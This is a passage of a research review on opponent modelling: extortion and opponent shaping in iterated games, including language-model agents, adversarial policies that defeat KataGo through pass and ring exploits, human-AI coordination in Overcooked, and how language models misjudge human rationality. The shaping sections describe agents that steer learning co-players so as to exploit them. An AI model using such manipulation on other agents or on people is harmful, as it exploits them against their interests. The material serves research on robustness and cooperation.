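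To avoid being extorted, an agent has to consider why its co-player chose its policy and whether that policy might change. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject an unfair split. If the agent refuses to cooperate with the extorter in the worked example, the agent loses 0.91 a round and the extorter loses 2.73. If the extorter is learning, the refusal may push it towards a fairer policy. *Outlearning extortioners* makes this argument for "unbending" strategies. If the extorter's policy is fixed, the agent loses the 0.91 and gains nothing from refusing.

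People often give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against programs with extortionate or generous policies. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

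### Shaping language-model agents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (October 2025) applied model-free shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and each chose its action by producing a single token. An ordinary learner received the previous round as input and updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper also received a running count of all outcomes so far, and updated only after every five games.

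Garcia Segura and colleagues tested exploitation in three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player 0. In matching pennies, each player got 1 or −1. In chicken, the two drivers got 2 each if both swerved and −5 each if they crashed. If only one swerved, that driver got 1 and the other 3.

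Two further games tested cooperation. In the stag hunt, both players got 4 if they hunted stag together and 1 if both hunted hare, while a player who hunted hare alone got 3 and the other got 0. The last game was the same prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual cooperation paid the shaper 6. The results are average payoffs per round after training, over five runs with a shaper:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner being shaped |
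|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken, the learner adapted correctly by swerving, which is the best response to a driver who never swerves. The shaper benefited by inducing this response.

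The first two games went further than extortion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner was cooperating almost all the time with a player that almost always defected, though it could have guaranteed itself 1 a round by defecting. Its model-error cost was therefore at least 0.9 a round. In matching pennies, the learner could have broken even by choosing at random. Both learners ended with habits that no longer suited the shaper's play.

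The shaper's extra information does not by itself explain its success. When one of two ordinary learners received a count of outcomes in the current game, it gained no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to gain one in chicken, where it scored 2.60 to its co-player's 1.38, but relabelling the co-player's actions reversed the result to 1.00 against 3.00. The relabelling had changed how the co-player tended to play before training. The shaper did well in all three games against co-players with different starting tendencies, earning between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma.

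Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent, which would be difficult against an unknown rival. They used only one small model. The players could not talk, so it is unclear whether negotiation would make a learner easier or harder to shape. The method relies on a co-player whose weights change between games. A deployed model with fixed weights would not learn this way, but it could still adapt in context, and in-context adaptation was enough for extortion in Weis and colleagues' much smaller networks.

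### Manipulation or a way to cooperate

One objection to opponent shaping is that it manipulates other agents. The shaper picks its actions for their effect on what another agent learns, and it may build trust only to exploit it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes, as a case study, how M-FOS first fosters cooperation and then moves to extortion and defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues also warn that an adversary could exploit learning agents without knowing anything about their internal workings.

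Defenders of shaping can reply that agents that ignore each other's learning often do badly too. Ordinary learners settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and 90% of language-model pairs settled on hunting hare in the stag hunt. When one agent was a shaper, every stag-hunt pair learned to hunt stag, and the learner's payoff tripled.

The experiments support each position under different conditions. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same method throughout, but whether the learner gained depended on the shaper's rewards. Raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 raised the learner's earnings from 0.10 to 2.86. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper had no such incentive to be fair, and the learner could not shape it in return.

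Being exploited can also leave a learner better off. Meulemans and colleagues tested this in a game where two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and where each can briefly freeze the other. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning and to freeze the agents less often. The learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples to pick.

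The case for shaping is strongest when both sides can do it, but in Meulemans and colleagues' mixed population, the agents that cooperated with each other kept extorting the naive learners. Without those learners, they would not have learned to cooperate. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate without continuing to extort anyone. The fixed players in their pool cannot be extorted because they never learn, and the agents extorted one another only as a stage in learning to cooperate.

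## Testing agents trained against copies of themselves

Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate by training against a varied pool of co-players. Developers more often use self-play, which trains an agent against copies of itself, sometimes including past versions. Agents trained this way have beaten human experts at Go and other games without playing against humans during training. They may have no explicit opponent model, but they acquire an implicit one because they learn what works against co-players that behave as they do.

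The goal of self-play is to find a policy that is a best response to itself. A high self-play score shows only how well the agent does with copies of itself, not how much reward it would lose by wrongly modelling a different co-player.

Assuming that a person will play perfectly can be riskier in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an agent moves first and a person replies. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to a shared reward of 8 if the person replies perfectly, but both get 1, the worst result in the game, if the person makes a mistake.

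An agent that has found the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can safely assume a perfect opponent. But in a game as large as Go, the agent encounters only a tiny fraction of the possible positions during training, mostly those that copies of itself tend to reach.

### Replacing the copy

A developer can test an agent trained against copies of itself by pairing it with a different co-player. In a competitive game, the most demanding co-player is an adversary trained against a frozen version of the agent. Timbers and colleagues trained such adversaries for poker. An adversary that fails to win proves little, because a better-trained one might succeed.

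Researchers can test cooperative agents with less effort by pairing agents from separate training runs, a method called cross-play. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Each training run settles on one side by chance, so a robot always passes its own copy but collides with robots from other runs half the time. With ten equally good conventions, robots from different runs would fail nine times out of ten, and their self-play scores would still be perfect. Carroll and colleagues mention a real case from the cooperative card game Hanabi, where agents trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would understand at once.

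Cross-play can't reveal a mistake that every run makes. For example, several independently developed Go programs share the weakness described below, and their games against one another had not exposed it. Pairing agents with people can reveal some shared mistakes, but it is slow and expensive, and people may conceal an agent's faults by adapting to them.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to enclose territory, and a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

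KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The search uses the same network to predict the opponent's replies, so KataGo chooses moves as if it were playing a copy of itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to exploit it. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, however, they could run KataGo's network on any position they liked. They could not read the network's weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack. Anyone who downloads an open-source program has at least this much access. The training worked as follows:

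1. The adversary starts with a randomly initialised network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and its own network for its own moves.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

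The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed as if the game were decided, and the adversary passed too. Under the computer rules used, the scattered stones prevented KataGo's territory from counting.

Wang and colleagues responded with a hand-coded defence that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The defended program was about as strong as the original and won all 1,000 games against the first adversary. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the defended program, they obtained a second adversary with a different method. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. These are its results:

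| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing defence | none | 100% |
| With the passing defence | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are based on 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions a move. More search helps, but it isn't a practical solution, because searching 10 million positions takes over an hour a move on a good home computer.

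Training the ring-building adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats people. Wang and colleagues were looking for this circular pattern because it shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

The adversary's own opponent model was also wrong, since it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo never searched. Against a KataGo that searched eight positions a move, the passing adversary won 15% of games with this simplified model and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search as well. But simulating the search didn't improve the ring-building adversary's results in tests of up to 128 positions a move, because KataGo's network misjudged the ring with or without search.

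### A confident wrong prediction

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until near the end. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed more gradually and were less confident.

KataGo's confidence therefore gave no warning. Its forecasts of the result were much more accurate in self-play, so a developer who checked them only on self-play games would have found little wrong. Developers have to check the forecasts in games against other kinds of opponent.

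The attack could also succeed without access to the opponent's network. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. A member of Wang's team, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. This player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

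For comparison, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). KataGo had at most 20 seconds for each move.

### Defences that work until the next adversary

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, again by capturing a ring.

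Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. One was a nine-round arms race that alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other was a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise.

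| Defence | Games lost to earlier adversaries | Games lost to a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from recorded attack positions | none | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

In the last column, the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move. All three defences look successful against old adversaries but fail against new ones. The new adversaries in the table also captured rings, but the rings differed in size or in the stones they enclosed. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had learned to handle only some of them.

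The defences did make attacks harder. In *Beyond the Board*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, a newly trained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 positions a move and 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the winner of the arms race, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. It won 81% of games at 512 positions a move, but only 4% at 4,096.

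Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It led the December 2023 version to give away two stones to set up a recapture of one, which a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade. The adversary won 91% of games when that version searched 512 positions a move, though more search largely prevented the attack.

Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause. An agent whose only opponent has the same strength and habits gains little from exploring unusual positions, so it can learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in ordinary games but fails when a group forms a ring.

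In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Both networks then faced the original ring-building adversary in 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of them, so self-play can't be the only cause of this weakness. Rings are probably also too rare in ordinary human games for a network to learn how to judge them.

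The second network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost 23.9% of its games. That is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. All three defences in the table had even lower loss rates against earlier adversaries.

Another remedy is to train against a population of opponents. One such method, PSRO, repeatedly trains a new policy against a mixture of the earlier ones. League training, which DeepMind used for StarCraft II, includes agents whose task is to exploit the others. Both Go papers suggest trying methods of this kind. In July 2026, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* gave results for both methods in a different two-player game. Policies trained by these methods were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained adversary eventually won more than half its games against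 every policy tested. It is still not known whether any Go program can withstand an adversary trained specifically against it.

### Overcooked with copies, models and people

Carroll and colleagues tested the self-play assumption in a cooperative game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for it to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. Each of the five kitchens poses a different problem. In one, the cooks keep getting in each other's way, and in another, neither can make soup alone.

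Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them into two halves. They trained a model on each half to copy what people did in similar situations. They used one model as a training partner and the other, the "proxy human", in place of a person in the tests. Only the agents meant to show the best achievable score had trained with the proxy human.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but their scores fell so far with the proxy human that they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. Agents trained in a population of three had the same problem. An agent trained with the first human model did much better than either, although that model was crude.

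Part of the fall in score is unavoidable, because the proxy human is a weaker cook than the agent's copy. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy human. The gap between that agent's score and the self-play agent's was large, and it estimates how much the self-play agent lost by having the wrong model of its partner.

They also tested agents that planned their moves, in the two kitchens where this was computationally feasible. One planner assumed its partner would follow the best joint plan, and revised the plan after every step. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored higher than any of the learning agents. Its score dropped sharply when it was paired with the proxy human, largely because it expected its partner to move efficiently and the proxy human was much slower.

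A planner that knew the proxy human's exact policy did much better. But a planner that used the other human model gained nothing, even though both models were built from the same kind of data. It often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward. Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from both human models to make planning feasible, so when a wrong prediction brought the two cooks to a standstill, they stayed stuck. The learning agent trained with the same imperfect model avoided these standstills, probably because its training partner acted partly at random and exposed it to many more situations.

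Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both the self-play and the population-trained agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

The overall advantage was smaller than in simulation, and it was statistically significant only when 41 games were left out. In most of those games, people hadn't tried to cooperate and had instead got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

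The gap was smaller partly because people adapted. In the most cramped kitchen, self-play agents always carried soup out by the same route, even with someone standing in the way, and people learned to move aside. The proxy human could not learn to do this. A team's score can therefore understate how wrong the agent's model is when the person compensates for its errors.

Other errors were harder to work around. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and waited for their human partner to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to move in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way. When Carroll and colleagues used each agent's policy to predict what people would do next, the self-play policies predicted poorly, and the models trained on human games did much better.

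### Training with more varied partners

Collecting human games is expensive, and a model built from a few of them will be wrong about many people. Carroll and colleagues suggested training agents with many imperfect models that together cover the range of human behaviour. Later methods differ mainly in where they get their variety of models.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains many self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each from the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then learns to work with all of them. Agents from different starting points develop different conventions, and the early copies resemble unskilled partners. In Overcooked games with people, the new agent scored higher than self-play agents, population-trained agents and an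 agent trained with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner.

All these training partners, however, are rewarded only for delivering soup. A person might like carrying plates, or avoid the onions, even when that slows the team down. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) therefore gives each training partner a hidden reward for certain events in the kitchen, in addition to the reward for the task. It then selects a varied set of these biased partners and trains an agent to adapt to them. This agent scored higher with real people than earlier methods did, and those people also rated it the most helpful partner.

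*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a generative model on recorded play by simulated agents, people or both. The model learns to summarise each partner's style as a short list of numbers and to act in that style. New numbers produce new partners, including some whose styles fall between those in the data, and a small set of human games can steer the choice of numbers towards more human-like partners. Agents trained with these partners did better with people, whether the original data came from people or simulations.

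The three studies used different people, kitchens and comparison agents, so their results don't give a reliable ranking of the methods. Each method also misses some kinds of partner. Fictitious Co-Play leaves out partners with unusual preferences, the second method includes only preferences that its designers thought to reward, and a generative model is unlikely to produce a playing style very different from those in its data.

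### What the original Overcooked leaves out

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The human model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may help simply by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the planners could handle any situation and still did badly with the wrong model of their partner.

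*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this explanation is largely right, at least for agents that learn. Gessler and colleagues kept self-play but also trained the agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. Agents from separate runs then worked well together in the original kitchens. They conclude that most earlier failures came from situations the agents had never encountered, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of whether partners can coordinate. In that game, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither has to work out what the other knows or means.

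The new version of the game hides some information from one of the cooks, such as the current recipe, and adds chance events. In these kitchens, training on every possible situation was not enough for agents from separate runs to work well together. If one cook knows the recipe and can communicate it only through its movements, the other has to know what those movements mean. Some kitchens require the partners to work out such a signal during the game.

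## Checking how language models read people

The Overcooked planners did badly with human-like partners largely because they planned as if those partners would be efficient. Language models can also overestimate how rational people are, at least when people choose between gambles, even though the models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Predicting choices between gambles

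*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. A problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and the dataset records how often they chose each option. Liu and colleagues kept the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave people feedback.

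They asked language models to predict one participant's choice, to predict the proportion of people choosing each option, or to choose as if they were participants. The table shows the first task, with the models reasoning step by step before answering. The rational benchmark is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of the gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

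| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the benchmark. GPT-4o followed expected value much more closely than Llama 3 70B did, but it was no better at predicting people's choices. When GPT-4o chose as if it were a participant, its correlation with the benchmark was still 0.90.

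Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions followed expected value less closely but still didn't reliably match human choices. GPT-4 Turbo's answers looked like a mixture of weighing the probabilities correctly and ignoring them. Llama 3 70B's mean squared error was lower without reasoning (0.11, versus 0.16 with it), partly because its quick answers varied when repeated, which produced intermediate proportions. If 60% of people choose a gamble, predicting that everyone will choose it gets the majority right but is still 40 percentage points off.

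Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. Its predictions became less rational, and closer to what people had chosen.

### Why the error is hard for people to see

A second experiment tested what language models infer from people's choices. It used 47 decisions from a psychology study by Jern and colleagues (2017), in which someone chooses between groups of items such as sweets. Taking sweet X and giving up both A and B suggests a stronger liking for X than taking X when nothing else is available. The models compared the decisions in pairs, judging which gave stronger evidence of a preference for X, and these judgements produced a ranking of the decisions.

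With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking and 0.95 with a rational model's. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation with people's ranking fell to 0.87, but was still higher than with any of the rational models' rankings.

People also interpret one another's choices as if they were rational, even though they often aren't. A reviewer who judges a model's predictions by whether they sound plausible may therefore make the same mistake as the model. Comparing the predictions with recorded choices avoids this problem.

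### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024. Work on newer models has mostly measured what they choose for themselves, which may differ from what they would predict a person would choose. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble instead of a sure amount 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 3% of the time when it had the lower one. For GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, the figures were 83% and 54%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise finds that models that reason before answering are more consistently rational.

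The trend doesn't extend to every kind of choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practicality, for instance by calling the purchase a treat. People's choices shift in the same direction. Sun and colleagues were testing a theory of human choice which predicts that such prompts also make people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but the models showed both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. Larger models and models that reasoned first were not reliably less affected by the wording.

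*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies and finds that, in games, language models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further than people from maximising its own payoff.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) finds that language models asked to stand in for people in operations-management experiments come closer than people to the best decisions on average. In one experiment, participants forecast demand from past sales, and researchers measured how strongly they reacted to new figures. The best value was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one, while people averaged 0.59 and 0.89. All the models reacted less than people did, which brought them closer to the best forecast in the stable market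 but further from it in the unstable one, so being too rational doesn't fully describe their error.

Prompting can help language models read people a little better. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT-5 predicted individual people's decisions from their earlier conversations. Its precision rose as the instructions put more emphasis on being human-like, but only to 0.615.

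### The guessing game

The guessing game that Cao and colleagues used can also show how language models read people. Each player picks a number, and the one closest to a fraction of the average wins. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 100 and the fraction is 2/3. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, nobody should guess above 67, so nobody should guess above 44, and so on down to 0. But real players stop this reasoning much earlier. If they average 36, the target is about 24, and a player who answers 0 because it assumes full rationality will lose to anyone who guesses 24.

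Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models the rules and a description of their opponents, taken from earlier experiments with people. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 scenarios. In nearly every case where a human average was available, the models guessed lower than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

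A guess below the human average is not by itself a mistake, however, since the target is also below it. A fairer comparison is with the human average multiplied by the fraction, which is close to the best guess in a large group. The table makes this comparison for four games with 18 players:

| Opponents | Fraction | Human average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
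|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Academic conference audience | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

By this standard, only Llama consistently overrated its opponents. Claude was close to the best guess in three of the four games. GPT-4o usually guessed too high, which suggests it expected less sophisticated play than it would have faced. GPT-4o mini gave answers similar to GPT-4o's.

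These guesses are harder to interpret because the prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that guesses 22 may be predicting what students will do and responding to that, or imitating a student. Asking each model to also state the average it expects would distinguish the two.

The descriptions changed the models' guesses, usually in the right direction. Claude guessed 8.5 on average against people who had done well on a test of careful reasoning, and 27.9 against people who had done badly. But some adjustments were too large. The best guess is about 7 points lower against the conference audience than against the economics students, but Gemini's guess fell by 16 points and Llama's by 15. Gemini also raised its average guess from 0.04 to 13.7 when told that its opponents were sad, although sadness had made no significant difference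 to how people played in the original experiment.

With only two players, an opponent model is unnecessary, because the target is always closer to the lower number and a guess of 0 can't lose. Yet the five language models reasoned about the opponent's likely number, and their average guesses against one first-year student ranged from 18.7 to 26.0.

Wording also affected the results. When Alekseenko and colleagues rephrased the rules for the undergraduate game with a fraction of 2/3, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 33.5, while Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. A single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model expects from people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests this more directly by having models play against recorded human games.

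### Whether models reason at a fixed depth

If a model always reasons to the same depth, descriptions and experience won't help it much. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 models, an older open-weight family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, each model's answers clustered around one or two numbers, while people's were spread over several depths of reasoning. The largest model answered 44.4, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100, almost every time. More random sampling widened the spread around a model's usual answer but didn't reproduce the mix of depths seen in people.

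Teo also used a ten-round game in which four players each choose how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with less. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, while average contributions rose slightly for models of every size. When given a figure for the others' average contribution, the largest model adjusted its own about as much as people do, but over a whole game it didn't revise its behaviour as people did.

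More recent models can reason to different depths if it is clear which depth they need. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed four games in which nearly every depth up to 10 leads to a different action. In one, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A player who doesn't reason about the opponent asks for 70. The best response to that is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and so on.

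When the prompt described the opponent's reasoning depth in these games, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was almost always within one step, usually reasoning one step too few. Its individual steps were mostly correct, so the error was in how many it took.

The models then had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. In the game just described, they were right in 81% to 91% of trials. In an auction where losers also pay their bids, they were right in 10% to 18%, and in a bargaining game in under 3%. The models were therefore much better at responding to a given depth than at inferring it.

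A correct prediction didn't always lead to a correct action either. The models often recognised opponents who did no strategic reasoning, but then reasoned several steps too far themselves. The opponents in these tests were computer-generated and each had a single depth of reasoning, so a group of real people, who reason to different depths, would pose a further problem.

### People misreading language models

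People can make the opposite error. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three. The guess closest to 2/3 of the group's average won £3. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models.

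Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Another four said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. This second reason is surprising because the prize is fixed, so sharing it doesn't increase the players' total earnings.

Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50. The students' expectations were badly wrong, but most of them still won, because any guess below 50 would have won. A student who chose 0, for example, faced an average of 33.3 and a target of 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. If the models had chosen 22 and 33, the target would have been 12.2, and 0 would have lost to 22.

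Some of the change may have come from practice, because the students always played against people first. Without the one session that began with this version of the game against people, the difference in average guesses shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. Some later models are closer to what the students expected. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, guessed 2.8 on average against undergraduates, which is close to the equilibrium play that some of these students had expected.

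### From choices to preferences

An assistant often has to predict what a person wants, not just what the person will do next. The usual method assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people, like the co-players in LOQA's model, choose better options more often but not always. If options A and B are worth U(A) and U(B) to the person, then

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

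The rationality parameter β is 0 for someone who chooses at random and large for someone who nearly always picks the better option. If a person picks A 73% of the time, β × (U(A) − U(B)) is about 1, so the difference in value is about 1 if β is 1 and about 0.2 if β is 5.

An agent that overestimates a person's rationality will thus underestimate how much the person cares. Suppose the agent can replace B with A, but doing so has a drawback worth 0.5 on the same scale. If β is 1 but the agent assumes 5, it won't make the replacement, and the person misses a net gain of 0.5. If β is 5 but the agent assumes 1, it will make the replacement for an improvement worth only 0.2, a net loss of 0.3.

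When the agent has seen only one choice, setting β too high causes a different problem, overconfidence. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that A is equally likely to be 1 unit better or 1 unit worse than B for the person, and then sees the person choose A. With β at 1, it should be 73% confident that the person prefers A. With β at 5, it will be more than 99% confident, even though the choice may have been a mistake.

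Repeated observations of the same choice determine only the product of β and the difference in value between the options, so the agent can't work out β from them alone. It also needs to observe some choices where it already knows that difference. If one option is known to be better by 1 and a person picks it 73% of the time, then β is about 1 for that kind of decision.

### How sensitive preference inference is to a wrong model

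If the only error is in β, and β is the same everywhere, all the inferred differences are wrong by the same factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that the agent still ranks every possible policy correctly in this case. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.

But the ranking can be wrong if people are more careful in some situations than in others. Suppose a person chooses lunch in a hurry, with a β of 1, and picks A over B 73% of the time. The same person chooses housing carefully, with a β of 5, and picks C over D 80% of the time. The real difference in value is 1 for the lunch options and 0.28 for the housing options. An agent that uses one β for both will wrongly conclude that the housing decision matters more to the person.

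Biases can mislead the agent even more than noise. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person walks to a nearby reward because they plan only a few steps ahead and overlook a larger, more distant one. An agent that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inferences much more than the irrationality itself did.

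Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate an agent's model of a person has to be for the agent to infer the person's reward. They first show that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, the agent can infer a badly wrong reward even if its model is arbitrarily close to the person's actual behaviour. Their proof relies on the person's behaviour differing from the model only at the exact actions the agent happened to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice.

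Their second result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make that choice more likely. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of behaviour, measured by KL divergence (the logarithmic measure used earlier for prediction errors). A more accurate model of behaviour therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward.

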